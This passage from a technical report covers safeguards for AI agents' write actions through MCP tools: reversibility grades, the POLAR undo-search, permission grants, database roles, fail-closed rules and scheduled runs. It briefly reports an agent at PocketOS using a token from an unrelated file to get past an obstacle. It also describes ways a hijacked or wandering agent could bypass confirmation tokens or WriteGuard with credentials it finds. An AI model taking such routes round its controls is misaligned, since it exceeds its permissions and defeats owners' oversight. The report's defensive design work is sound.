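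The hints matched the registry much more often for reads than for writes. Of the 303 comparable tools graded R0 in the registry, the hints matched on 280, or 92%. Of the 178 others, they matched on only 83, or 47%, and 73 of those were R4. If the registry is right, the hints seem reasonably reliable for identifying reads and much less reliable for distinguishing kinds of writes. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had hints that marked them as read-only. A client that skipped confirmation for read-only tools would have run these ten without asking, so a builder should examine such disagreements first, whichever label is wrong.

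Sufi separately reviewed 150 of the registry's tools. He rated 148 and left two unrated because he lacked evidence about how they worked. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

| Registry label | Tools rated | Same rating in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Agreement was good at the two ends of the scale and poor in the middle. Sufi gave a higher grade to 30 of the 31 tools labelled R1, moving half of them to R2. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, which a tool's name and description rarely specify.

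Nobody had tested what each tool does and whether its effects can be reversed, so there were no established correct answers to compare with, and 75 out of 148 can't be read as an accuracy of about 51%. Sufi co-authored the scheme, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI's proposals in batches. At least one AI recommendation, the one for browser_find, was wrong. The sample also contained every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the result wouldn't carry over to the whole registry even if all of his ratings were correct.

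The comparison with MCP's hints has the same problem because it compares the server authors' judgements with Waghmare and Sufi's drafts. The software also passed all 738 checks of Waghmare and Sufi's argument rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules. The checks therefore show that the software follows the rules, without testing whether the rules are right. Waghmare and Sufi are open about all of this. Their results are most useful as a warning about R1. Before letting an agent make a change on the grounds that it can be restored, a builder should try restoring it.

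### Searching for a way back at run time

Just before an agent makes a write, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it. The software searches using the current data and a hand-written description of how the system's tools affect one another. It then scores each step in the sequence by type.

| Relation between the tools | Score |
|---|---|
| T1: another tool exactly reverses the change | *w* |
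| T2: the change can be reversed while a stated condition holds | *w* if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
| T3: another tool makes up for the change at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4: the change uses something up for good | 0 |
| T5: the change reaches an outside party | 0 |

Here *w* is the description writer's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1, and the loss is a fraction the writer also sets. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step. In the main tests, POLAR refused any write that scored below 0.80 or had no complete sequence. Suppose an airline tool can make up for a changed flight by rebooking at a fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the call goes ahead. If the loss is 0.2, the score falls to 0.72 and POLAR refuses the call.

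The decimal scores look more precise than they are. The 979 sequences approved in the tests received only four different scores, each fixed by the type of relation and the weights the authors chose. In practice, POLAR also sorts writes into a few classes. Its advantage over a fixed list is that it checks current data, so the same tool can pass at one time and fail later if the condition for reversing it no longer holds.

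Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, setting and method, and scored whether the agent completed the task properly. POLAR beat the unguarded agent in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On the airline tasks, it raised four models' average scores by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, it often lowered scores, in one model's case by 0.24. The writes it blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which customers may be entitled to request.

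A higher score doesn't mean that POLAR prevented harm. Nobody had labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, and an agent can score better simply by making fewer unwise changes. One result on the airline tasks suggests that this may explain much of the gain. A version that accepted only exact inverses refused almost every write, because no airline tool had one. It raised one model's score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in a separate run. The difference is too small to show that either version is better, and it gives no sign that the search achieves more than refusing almost every write.

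POLAR also depends on its hand-written description as heavily as Waghmare and Sufi's scheme depends on its labels. If the description omits a tool, the search finds no way to undo the call and refuses it. An incomplete entry is more dangerous. Suppose the entry for update_address says that a second call restores the old address but omits that the first call also sends the new one to the courier. POLAR then finds what looks like a perfect inverse and approves the write. It never tests the sequence it finds, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone needs to reverse the change. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the two methods could work together but haven't tested this.

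### Grades for the shop's six tools

The grades below assume that the server behaves as documented and that the agent has only these six tools, plus permission to delete files in the shop's private reports folder.

| Tool | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| find_orders | R0 | It only looks up data, has no option to save a file and notifies nobody |
| export_report | R4, or R1 if the destination is the private folder | The agent can delete a private file but can't recall a report that has gone outside |
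| update_address | R3, or R1 if the server has saved the old address and no order is with the courier | Once a courier has the new address, a person has to sort out the delivery |
| issue_refund | R3 | Getting the money back depends on the customer or the payment company |
| send_email | R4 | The customer may read the message at once |
| delete_customer | R4, or R3 if a clerk can restore a saved copy | The agent has no tool for recreating the record |

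The grade of export_report depends on its arguments. Its destination can be a folder, an email address or a web address, so the grade starts at R4. A single rule lowers it to R1 when the destination is exactly the private folder, where the server gives every report a new filename and can't overwrite an old one. A missing or unfamiliar destination leaves the grade at R4. A rule that instead lowered the grade whenever the destination contained no @ sign would keep email addresses at R4 but let the agent upload customer data to any website.

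The grade of issue_refund doesn't depend on the amount. A mistaken $5 refund is no easier to recover from a customer than a $500 one, and may not be worth pursuing. The owner may well still want to let the agent make small refunds on its own because the loss would be small. Some would grade refunds higher. Zhai and colleagues, for example, class a settled payment as irreversible.

The grade for update_address depends on the state of the order as well as the call's arguments. A call with the same customer and new address can be R1 on Monday and R3 on Tuesday, after the courier has collected the parcel. The server therefore has to look up the order when the call arrives, much as POLAR checks current data. If the lookup fails, the grade stays at R3.

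## Blocking writes by default and granting them one at a time

A grade doesn't block calls by itself. Even if the owner has graded delete_customer as R4, the agent's call will go through unless a program blocks it. Each call passes through several programs between the agent and the shop's database, and any of them could block it.

### Where to block a write

Suppose the owner wants to stop the agent from deleting customers. She could do it in five places.

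| Place | How it blocks delete_customer | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The server doesn't offer the tool | A call by name, if the code behind the tool still runs |
| Server | The server receives the call and refuses it | A bug in the check, or a program that connects straight to the database |
| Gateway | A program between the client and the server stops the call | A client that connects to the server directly |
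| Cloud access policy | The cloud provider denies the caller permission | A tool with the wrong label, or a route outside the policy |
| Database role | The server's database account has no right to delete customers | Any change within the account's rights, however unwise |

Leaving the tool off the list is easy and keeps the agent from wasting time trying to use it. But a client may hold an old copy of the list, and a program can call a tool it has never seen listed. The server therefore also has to refuse the call, or start up without the code behind the tool. Leaving a tool off the list suits permanent limits better than temporary ones, because the Model Context Protocol specification forbids the list from changing as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. If the agent has used up its refunds for the night, the server should keep listing issue_refund and refuse the calls.

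The server has access to the arguments, the state of the order and any limits the owner has set, so it's the natural place to check a refund's amount. But server checks can have bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes one in the MCP project's filesystem server, which lets agents work with files inside directories chosen by the operator. In versions before 2025.7.1, a symbolic link (a file that points to another place on the disk) could give an agent access to files it wasn't meant to reach. Running the server under an operating-system account with no rights to those files would still have blocked the access.

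A gateway applies one set of rules to many servers. It can also check some arguments without reading the message body, because Model Context Protocol lets a server mark arguments that the client must copy into an HTTP header. Only text, yes-or-no values and whole numbers can be copied this way, so the shop would have to express refunds in cents. The specification advises against copying personal data, so the server would have to enforce any rule about a customer's address. The server also has to check that the header matches the message, or a caller could get a $5,000 refund past the gateway by putting $50 in the header.

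The database role is the last check before the data changes, and it should work even if all the others have failed. If the server connects with an account that owns the database, one misclassified tool is enough to lose the customer table. The shop can create a separate role for the agent's calls instead. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, two lines give it what it needs:

```
GRANT SELECT ON orders, customers TO order_agent;
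GRANT UPDATE (delivery_address) ON customers TO order_agent;
```

This role can read both tables and change one column. If it has no other rights, a deletion fails whether it comes from a bug in the server or from an agent that has found the role's password. Clerks who need to delete customers can use a different role.

Stored functions can weaken this protection. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function, and a developer can set a function to run with its owner's rights. A role with no right to close accounts could then close one by running `SELECT close_account(42)`, so the owner has to revoke the default right to call such functions.

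A database role also can't block writes in outside systems, such as refunds made through the payment company or emails sent through a mail provider. For those, the last check is whatever limit the provider can put on the shop's API key. If the provider offers no limits, the last check is the shop's own server, which therefore needs careful testing.

### A label mistaken for a control

The filesystem server also shows the effect of relying on a label instead of these checks. It has 14 tools, four of which write: write_file, edit_file, create_directory and move_file. Until November 2025 it sent no hints, so many clients treated every tool as a write and asked for confirmation before reading a file. iqdoctor (2025) proposed a code change that added hints so that clients could tell reads from writes and see which calls were safe to repeat, and a maintainer accepted it the next day. The change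 didn't block any writes, and its description didn't claim that it would.

The labels themselves were good. The GitHub issue *Request: Add missing tool annotations*, filed after an automated scan, calls the server "the gold standard" for hints and says no other official server labels every tool.

*Read-only intent not enforced in MCP server*, failuresmith's entry in an online catalogue of software failures, gives a short reproduction of the enforcement problem. A user starts the server intending it to be read-only, but the tool list still includes the four write tools, and calls to them succeed. The entry attributes this to startup code that always registered the write tools, while the read-only intention existed only as a hint.

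failuresmith files this as an incident, but the entry doesn't describe any lost files or name anyone who was affected. The reproduction also notes that the server had no read-only setting, so the operator had no way to tell it what was intended. The server didn't ignore an instruction. The mistake was to assume that a hint would work like one, which failuresmith generalises in *Read-only Enforcement Gap*.

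Model Context Protocol (2026) separates hints from contracts, and applying that distinction would have revealed the mistake. A safeguard that works only when the label is true needs a contract, and software that can refuse the call has to enforce that contract.

failuresmith proposes a --read-only option that leaves the write tools unregistered and makes any call to them fail. The entry mentions an upstream code change with tests for this. The ordinary configuration still offers writes, however. Anthropic (2026) lists a connector built on version 2026.7.4 of the server, and all four write tools are there. A competing filesystem server listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has a --read-only option that removes tools. People who use the original server can run it in a container, a sandbox with its own view of the disk, and attach the directory as read-only. The operating system then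 refuses every write to that directory, whatever tools the server offers.

### Designs from Zscaler, Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Zscaler, a network security company, has an MCP server through which agents can manage its customers' security rules. According to Zscaler's *Write Operations*, every installation starts without write tools. To enable them, an operator has to turn on a switch and list the permitted tools, and the switch does nothing without the list. For example, the list "zpa_create_*,zia_update_*" permits creation in one product and updates in another, but no deletions.

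The asterisk matches any text, so the safety of the list depends on how people write it. The pattern "zpa_*" permits every write in that product, presumably including write tools that Zscaler adds after the pattern is written. Full tool names take longer to type but don't have this problem.

Zscaler's server also asks for confirmation before every deletion, and operators can't turn this off. If the client can display a question, a person answers it. Other clients receive a token, which the agent must send back with the same call. The token works once, only for those arguments, and expires after five minutes by default. But an agent under an attacker's control can send the token back without asking anyone. Zscaler acknowledges this and says that for clients that can't display a question, the strongest control is to leave write tools off and keep the list of allowed write tools narrow.

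Google Cloud puts the block in its access policies. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a rule that denies all callers permission to use a tool when this condition holds:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The expression looks up the tool's read-only label and uses the first "false" if there is no label. An unlabelled tool therefore counts as a write, and Google Cloud refuses the call. If someone changed that "false" to "true", Google Cloud would allow calls to every unlabelled tool, so a reviewer should check that value first.

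An owner can apply the rule to one project or a whole organisation, and it works even if an agent is misconfigured, provided the labels are correct. It can't distinguish an address change from a deletion, because the label has only two values. The rule covers only the permission to call MCP tools, so if the agent also has credentials for an ordinary Google Cloud API, the owner has to restrict those separately.

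Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, built WriteGuard, a shared layer for the MCP servers that its employees' agents use. In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson say those agents now reach 27 servers, up from 13 in April, and that all the servers began as read-only. Cloudflare didn't want to rely on confirmation prompts in the client, because they work differently in each client and users can turn them off. WriteGuard gives each tool one of four risk tiers.

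| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Search issues, read a proposed code change |
| Minimal impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read |
| Contained write | Add a comment, update an issue |
| Critical | Merge code, start a deployment, delete records in bulk |

Each tool also has its own on-off setting. Cloudflare has turned off the tool that merges code, because a merge usually starts a deployment. If an agent reviewing a change tries to merge it, WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's code runs and records the attempt.

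The tiers don't rank operations by how reversible they are. A sample configuration classes sending an email as a contained write and switches it on, while Waghmare and Sufi would rate it R4. Roe-Meschke and Johnson don't say whether a tool with no configuration starts on or off, and it's worth checking before adopting the product, which is in private beta.

Their article opens with an imaginary engineer whose cleanup agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. WriteGuard would label those changes as the agent's work, making them easier to find and repair, but it wouldn't stop them if closing tickets was switched on. The agent acts with the engineer's permissions, which include closing tickets, and the design as described doesn't limit how many it can close. Zscaler's and Google Cloud's documents don't describe such a limit either. All three designs control which tools an agent can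 use, so an owner who wants to limit the damage a permitted tool can do needs a more detailed grant.

### What a grant should contain

A grant for the shop's night run could look like this.

| Field | Value | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | issue_refund | The agent could also delete customers |
| Target | Orders that the warehouse has marked as returned, one refund each | The agent could refund any order, or pay the same one five times |
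| Caller | The night agent's own credential | Another program could use the grant |
| Count | 20 refunds | The agent could make thousands of small refunds |
| Amount | At most $100 each | One refund could empty the account |
| Expiry | 06:00 the same morning | Unused refunds could remain available for months |

The target can be a condition instead of a list of order numbers, which the owner may not know in advance. A condition works as long as the server can check it and the agent can't change the result. For example, if only returned orders are eligible, an agent with a tool for marking orders as returned could make any order eligible.

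The count and the amount together cap the damage:

20 × $100 = $2,000 a night.

The cap holds even if the agent gets every refund wrong or an attacker controls it completely. At the earlier error rate of one in 2,000, the expected loss is only 20 × 1/2,000 × $100, or $1 a night. That average doesn't show how much a single night could lose when errors share a cause. A misleading sentence in the returns policy could make the agent wrongly approve all 20 refunds, and the cap is meant to limit the loss in such cases.

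The cap still covers only one night. If the owner issues the same grant every evening and nobody checks the results, the shop could lose $60,000 in 30 days. If refunds normally total about $600 a night, she can also limit the nightly total to $800, which cuts the worst case by 60% and still allows individual refunds of $100.

For tools that don't move money, the owner has to use an estimated loss instead of an amount. If wrongly deleting a customer costs the shop $20,000, a grant for five deletions puts $100,000 at risk, which is a good reason to leave delete_customer out of the night run.

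The cap holds only if the server counts correctly. failuresmith describes a quota that admitted one item too many because the code refused a request only when the number already admitted exceeded the limit, rather than when it reached the limit. With the same error, the shop would make a 21st refund, and its effective cap would be $2,100.

Calls that arrive together can exceed a limit. Suppose an agent limited to 20 refunds has made 19 and sends two more at once. If the server checks both before recording either, both pass. The server has to check the count and reserve a place in one indivisible step, before any money moves. If the payment company then fails to reply, the server should keep the place reserved, because the customer may have received the money.

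The server also has to know who is calling. The client fills in its own name in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) request, so the server should identify the caller from its credential instead. A grant's reference number shouldn't be enough to authorise a write. The server should check the caller's authorisation on every call, so that an agent that sees another program's grant number in a log can't use it. MCP includes similar advice for identifiers of shopping carts and other stored state.

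The agent must not be able to create or edit grants, because it could then give itself permission for any write. During the day shift, a clerk can issue a grant when the agent needs one, but a scheduled run must have its grant before it starts.

### What happens when something goes wrong

A builder who follows the fail-closed rule must still decide how to handle each kind of fault. These are reasonable decisions for the shop.

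| Fault | Does the write go ahead? | What the server returns |
|---|---|---|
| The policy service is down | No, unless the owner has named it as an exception and the server has its own copy of the grant | A tool error saying that the permission check is unavailable |
| The tool is unknown | No | A protocol error |
| The tool has no hint | Only if a grant names that tool | Without a grant, a tool error saying that the tool needs one |
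| The grant has expired | No, even if some of its refunds are unused | A tool error giving the expiry time |
| The arguments are malformed | No | A tool error naming the argument and the expected format |

Builders can soften the rule about the policy service by caching its approvals. If the server caches each approval for an hour, a short outage doesn't interrupt the shop's work, but the agent may be able to keep using a grant that the owner withdraws during that hour. Five minutes may be a fair compromise for address changes. For refunds, the server should check with the policy service every time. Reads such as find_orders can continue during an outage if the server doesn't need the policy service to decide who may see the data.

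If a tool is blocked because it has no hint, the owner can still grant it by name after finding out what it does. A later hint shouldn't unblock the tool by itself, because a mistaken read-only hint would then let it run without permission.

A server should reject malformed arguments instead of repairing them. A refund request for "1.000" could mean one dollar or, in German notation, a thousand. A server that guesses may send the wrong sum and record it as an ordinary success, whereas rejecting the request only requires the agent to make one more call.

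### What a refusal should tell the agent

MCP can report a failure as a tool error or a protocol error, and the choice affects whether the model sees it. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the guide to its TypeScript library, explains that the model reads a tool error and can recover from it, but never sees a protocol error. The specification does allow clients to show protocol errors to the model, but a builder can't count on them doing so.

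A Model Context Protocol proposal classifies calls to unknown tools as protocol errors and invalid arguments as tool errors, so that a model can read what was wrong with an argument, such as a date, and fix it. Without that explanation, the model fails at a task it could have finished.

Refusing permission is different, because the server doesn't want the agent to find a way to make the call succeed. A tool error is still the better choice. Without an explanation, the agent may take the refusal for a technical fault and retry or look for another route. For a refund above the limit, the server could return this:

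> The refund for order 5512 was refused because the request was for $140 and the limit is $100. No money has moved. Retrying or splitting the refund won't work. A clerk can review the request after 09:00. Continue with the other orders.

The message tells the agent that nothing changed, so the agent won't report the refund as done or try to reverse it. The message also gives the agent something else to do. The grant allows only one refund per order because the statement about splitting has to be true.

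A refusal message shouldn't include what the agent needs to get past the refusal. Zscaler's token message does, since it includes the token and explains how to send it back. That is unavoidable when the agent carries the approval, but there is no reason for an outright refusal to include a password, the address of the settings page or the name of another tool with the same effect.

Hiding the $100 limit would mostly make legitimate runs waste calls. It would do little to stop an attacker from planning a series of $99 refunds, because the attacker could find the limit by trying a few amounts. The nightly cap applies either way.

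### Other credentials within the agent's reach

Even after a polite and accurate refusal, the agent may try something else. At PocketOS, the agent used a token from an unrelated file to get past an obstacle. If the shop's agent can read a file containing the payment company's key, it can send refunds directly to that company. Those calls would bypass the server, so its grant, count and expiry wouldn't apply.

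Ordinary file tools make this more likely than it sounds. Developers often keep passwords and keys in a file named .env inside the project folder, where an agent has good reason to work. According to the comparison on Glama, dated 2 November 2026, the official filesystem server doesn't block such files, while the competing server does by default. The competitor's developer presumably wrote the comparison, but the claim is easy to check. Blocking familiar filenames helps, but it won't protect a key pasted into a spreadsheet.

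It's better to keep the keys off the agent's machine. The shop's order server can hold the payment key and make the refund itself, so the agent needs only a credential for that server. The agent should also run under its own operating-system account, without access to the clerk's saved logins, and with network rules that block direct connections to the payment company and the database.

Cloudflare's approach needs the same care. Its agents work with an employee's permissions, which keeps responsibility clear and prevents an agent from doing more than that employee could. But some agents run on employees' computers. If one of them can use a command line and finds the employee's own GitLab token, it could merge code without going through WriteGuard.

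An owner can look for these routes by logging in as the agent and listing every file, environment variable and network address it can reach. The owner should add any credential they find to the list of writes, along with everything it permits. If nobody can remove the credential, the owner should reduce its permissions through the company that issued it.

### Changing the default for existing users

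A new interface can start with writes off, but an older one has users whose programs already depend on writes. Suddenly switching them off would stop work that was going well.

GitHub Actions, a service for running automated jobs such as tests, has jobs use a credential called GITHUB_TOKEN, which by default could both read and write. In 2023 GitHub decided that this was too permissive and made the token read-only by default, with an option to switch it back. The change didn't affect existing enterprises, organisations or repositories.

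This avoided breaking anyone's jobs, but everyone who already had the old default kept it. Some new repositories got the old default too. A new repository in a personal account got a read-only token, but one in an organisation inherited the organisation's setting, so an organisation that existed before the change and never touched its settings would keep creating repositories whose tokens had write access. The same applied to new organisations inside an existing enterprise.

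GitHub's choice is easy to defend for a service with a huge number of users whose jobs it can't inspect. A smaller operator can go further. Suppose several programs already use the shop's interface with all writes on. The owner can require grants for new programs immediately. She can record the existing programs' writes for a month without blocking any, then draft a grant for each program based on what it did. If the busiest night had 14 refunds and the largest was $85, a limit of 20 refunds a night, each up to $100, leaves some room.

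A person has to review the drafts, because the record may include writes that nobody wanted. The record will also miss jobs that run once a year, so the owner should ask the people responsible for each program about those. Before the new rule takes effect, the server can log for a week or two which calls it would have refused. It can then start enforcing the rule on a date announced in advance, preferably a Tuesday morning, when the people who can fix a missing grant are at work.

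Some programs won't be ready by that date. The owner can give each of them a temporary grant for its old writes, with an expiry date and a named person who must request any extension. Without an expiry date, the grant would remain until someone removed it, as with the old defaults at GitHub, where an organisation keeps write access until someone changes it.

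## Scheduled, recurring and event-triggered runs

The shop's grant for the night run expires at 06:00, and the owner issues another like it the next evening. After a few weeks she will probably set the server to renew it automatically, because approving the same six lines every evening feels pointless. The server will then renew the grant every night based on that one decision.

### Why a timer changes the risk

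A scheduled write happens after someone has decided on it, sometimes months later, with nobody watching. By contrast, a clerk who approves a refund decides about one order at the time and sees what happens.

Repetition alone makes a small risk large. Suppose each nightly run has a 0.1% chance of making a bad write. The chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 0.306,

or about 31%. If the same job ran every hour, the chance would be above 99.9%. To keep the yearly risk of the nightly job at 1%, the owner would need a chance of about 1 in 36,000 per run. A trial month can't establish that. A job that goes wrong one night in 50 still has a better than even chance of getting through 30 nights without a fault.

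The 0.1% is an assumption, not a measured accident rate, and the formula also assumes that each night's errors are independent of other nights' errors. In practice, a change in circumstances can cause the same error every night. Suppose the warehouse starts using the status "returned" for parcels that the courier couldn't deliver and will send out again. The grant allows refunds on returned orders, so the night agent now refunds customers who will still get their goods, even though nobody changed the grant or the agent. With two such orders a night at $60 each, the loss over a month is $3,600. The cap limits the loss per night, but the errors continue until someone reads the results and notices them.

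When events trigger runs, outsiders can also influence how often the agent runs. If each disputed charge starts a run that allows 20 refunds, ten disputes allow 200. The owner should therefore set the cap for event-triggered runs per day rather than per run.

### Missed runs

A scheduler that restarts after being off for five nights could run a missed nightly job five times, once or not at all, depending on the product and its settings.

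Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, has a scheduler called CronJob. According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, which covers version 1.36, a late job has no starting deadline unless the owner sets one. If someone suspends a job without a deadline and later switches it back on, the missed jobs start immediately. An owner who suspends the night run because it's misbehaving and switches it back on at 11:00 could set off refunds in the middle of the working day. After more than 100 missed starts, however, Kubernetes logs an error and doesn't start the job. A job that runs every minute reaches that limit in under two hours.

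By default, version 2 of Apache Airflow, an open-source scheduler used mainly for data processing, ran a job once for every interval it had missed. Version 3.3 runs only the latest one by default, according to Apache Airflow's *Dag Runs*. An owner can turn the old behaviour back on, and it then also applies after a pause.

Running every missed interval makes sense for a job that produces a daily sales report, because each day needs its own report. The refund job processes whatever is pending, so a single run can deal with the backlog. If the server issued a new grant with a $2,000 cap to each of the five late runs, the shop could lose $10,000 in one morning. The server should instead tie each grant to the scheduled time, so that the grants for missed nights expire before the late runs can use them.

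Anthropic's desktop app can run scheduled Claude tasks on the user's own computer, but only while the app is open and the computer is awake. After a gap, the app checks the past seven days for missed runs and starts one catch-up run for the most recent. Anthropic warns that a task set for 9 am might therefore run at 11 pm, and suggests writing a time check into the prompt. That may be enough for a summary of the day's work, but the expiry time in the grant works better for a refund because the server enforces it however the model interprets the prompt.

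### Overlapping runs

A slow run may still be working when the next one is due. By default, Kubernetes starts the new run alongside the old one. The owner can choose "Forbid", which skips the new run, or "Replace", which stops the old one and starts the new one. Replace is risky for writes because it can stop a run that has paid a customer but not yet recorded the payment. Forbid is safer, but a run that hangs can block all later ones.

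Neither setting applies across two different jobs. The shop's dispute agent and its night agent could both find order 5498 unpaid at 02:03 and refund it twice. Kubernetes also doesn't guarantee exactly one job per scheduled time. It may occasionally create two or none, so its documentation recommends making jobs idempotent. Anthropic's desktop app skips a run if the previous one is still going, but its cloud service starts a separate session for every GitHub event, so two quick updates to the same code produce two sessions.

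The shop's server therefore has to prevent double refunds itself. When a refund request arrives, the server checks the order's status and marks the order as "refund in progress" in one indivisible step. It then refuses requests for that refund from any other agent or clerk until the first request has a known result.

### Time zones

Schedulers commonly use cron expressions, which give the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. The expression `0 2 * * *` means 02:00 every day in the scheduler's time zone, which may not be the shop's.

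| Scheduler | Default time zone | When the job runs for a shop in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud tasks | UTC | 21:00 in winter and 22:00 in summer |
| Claude desktop tasks | The computer's local time | 02:00, if the computer is in New York |
| Kubernetes CronJob | The local time of the program that controls the schedule | 02:00, only if that program uses New York time |

If an owner moves a task from her desktop to the cloud and copies the cron expression unchanged, the job will run in the evening, when clerks may still be working on the same orders. Anthropic's cloud service lets her specify the time zone in the expression with a CRON_TZ= prefix, but Kubernetes rejects that prefix and has a separate time-zone field.

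Daylight saving time complicates jobs scheduled in local time. On one Sunday in March, clocks in most of the United States jump from 02:00 to 03:00, so a job set for 02:00 has no valid start time that night. In November, the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 happens twice. Scheduling in UTC avoids both problems, but the job's local time then shifts by an hour twice a year.

The grant's expiry needs a time zone too. If the server reads "06:00" as UTC, the New York grant ends at 01:00 local time in winter, before the job starts, and the server refuses every refund, which is annoying but safe. For a shop in Tokyo, the same mistake keeps the grant open until 15:00 local time.

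### Retries after a timeout

At 02:04 the shop's server sends the payment company a request to refund $80 on order 5498, which cost the customer $400. The payment company sends the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The server can't distinguish a failed request from a lost reply, so it retries three times. Each time, the payment company sends another $80 and the reply is lost again.

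| Request | Total paid without a key | Total paid with a key |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | $80 | $80 |
| First retry | $160 | $80 |
| Second retry | $240 | $80 |
| Third retry | $320 | $80 |

A payment company may refuse to refund more than the customer paid, but that wouldn't help here because the $320 refunded is less than the $400 paid. The grant's limit of one refund per order doesn't help either, because the agent made only one call and the server sent the other requests. If this happened to every refund in one night, the $2,000 cap would allow $8,000 in refunds.

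The usual remedy is an idempotency key. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) defines it as a unique value that the client generates so that the server can recognise retries of the same request. The payment company stores the key with the result of the first attempt. When the key arrives again, the company returns the stored result instead of sending the money again.

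For the night run, the shop's server can build the key from the task, the scheduled time and the order:

```
night-refunds/2026-11-10T07:00Z/5498
```

The scheduled time in the key has to be the time the run was due, not the time it started, so that the keys still match if the run crashes and restarts at 02:20 or Kubernetes creates two jobs for the same night. Since version 1.32, Kubernetes has attached the scheduled time to every job that a CronJob creates, where the program can read it. The order number distinguishes different refunds in the same run.

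The server should build the key, not the agent. A language model that retries after an error may well make up a new key, and the payment company would then treat the retry as a new refund.

This key protects the shop for only one night. If the outcome is still unknown in the morning and the order still looks unpaid, the next night's run will use a new key and may pay again. Leaving the scheduled time out of the key would help only while the payment company still stores the key. In the first version of its API, the payment company Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, which is about when a nightly job runs again. A request that reuses a deleted key can execute again.

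Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises customers to stop retrying after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened to the original request. It gives similar advice for a server error with status 500, since the refund may have gone through despite the error. The shop's server should therefore mark such an order as "outcome unknown" and leave it out of later runs until a lookup or a clerk has determined whether the refund went through.

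Sources disagree somewhat about how to make keys. Stripe accepts keys derived from an identifier such as a shopping cart's ID. Jena and colleagues recommend random identifiers, because a client that guesses another client's key might be able to retrieve its stored results. A payment company can reduce that risk by combining each key with information about the client that sent it. If the shop isn't sure that its payment company does this, it can generate a random key and save it with the task, scheduled time and order before sending the first request. A restarted run then reuses the saved key.

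The header isn't an Internet standard yet. The current proposal, version 08, is an active working group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It was published on 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. It recommends that servers return an error if the key is missing, if a client reuses it for a different request, or if a client retries while the first request is still running. Each server decides how long to keep keys. Stripe, Adyen and several other companies already use a header with this name, and PayPal has its own version under another name, so a builder has to read each provider's rules.

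### Claude Code's cloud tasks

Anthropic also runs scheduled tasks on its own servers. An owner saves a prompt, chooses the code repositories and connectors (links through MCP to outside services, such as an issue tracker or a chat program), and sets a schedule, a GitHub event or an API call as the trigger. The feature is a research preview, and Anthropic has changed it noticeably this year, as shown by the differences between the current documentation and the June version of Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*.

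| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors in a new task | All of the owner's | All of the owner's |
| Approval during a run | None | A classifier decides most actions, and some runs wait for a person |
| Where the agent pushes code | Only to branches whose names start with claude/, unless the owner lifts the limit | To such branches, unless the prompt names another |

The connectors are on by default, and Anthropic tells owners to remove the ones a task doesn't need, because Claude can use them to write data. An owner who connected her e-mail account to ask questions about it during the day therefore also gives the night task access to it, unless she removes the connector. A task's default environment can reach only a list of approved addresses, but this limit doesn't cover connectors, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

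In the usual mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. The classifier can make mistakes, but it is stricter than the June setup, which had no check. The run still stops and waits for a person to respond when certain actions need approval or after repeated blocks.

Waiting is safe when nobody answers an approval request, but it can prevent the rest of the job from finishing. If the shop's run stops at 02:10 with 14 refunds left and nobody answers until 09:00, the grant will have expired. The clerk's approval lets the run continue, but the shop's server refuses the refunds. Refusing is correct, since some of those orders may have changed overnight, but it leaves 14 customers waiting because of one doubtful action.

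The desktop app has a similar problem. As a workaround, Anthropic suggests that the user do one test run by hand and choose "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs skip most of them. The user can review and revoke these standing permissions, but Anthropic mentions no expiry date or limit on their number.

Anthropic doesn't treat the saved prompt as consent. The trigger shows only that an authorised session stored the prompt earlier, so a line such as "I approve all deletions" can't count as the owner's approval during a run. This rule is sensible because whoever wrote that line couldn't have known which records the agent would find. Anthropic labels text that arrives with an API call as untrusted data, and Claude is supposed to ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt refers to it. Both rules depend on the model following them, so the shop's server still needs its own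 rules.

The rule about branches, by contrast, has loosened. A branch is a separate line of changes in a code repository, and the June version limited the agent to its own branches unless the owner changed a setting. In the November version, a sentence in the prompt is enough to make the agent use a different branch. Anthropic now refers owners to GitHub's branch protection rules. But when a task runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, GitHub applies those rules to the owner's account, so the task can bypass any rule that the owner can.

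A run marked "Succeeded" may have done none of its work, because the status means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Blocked requests, missing tools and unfinished work appear only in the transcript. For example, if a daily refund job were missing its connector, every refund would fail, but the owner would still see each run marked "Succeeded" and might not learn of the problem until a customer complained.

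### Codex automations

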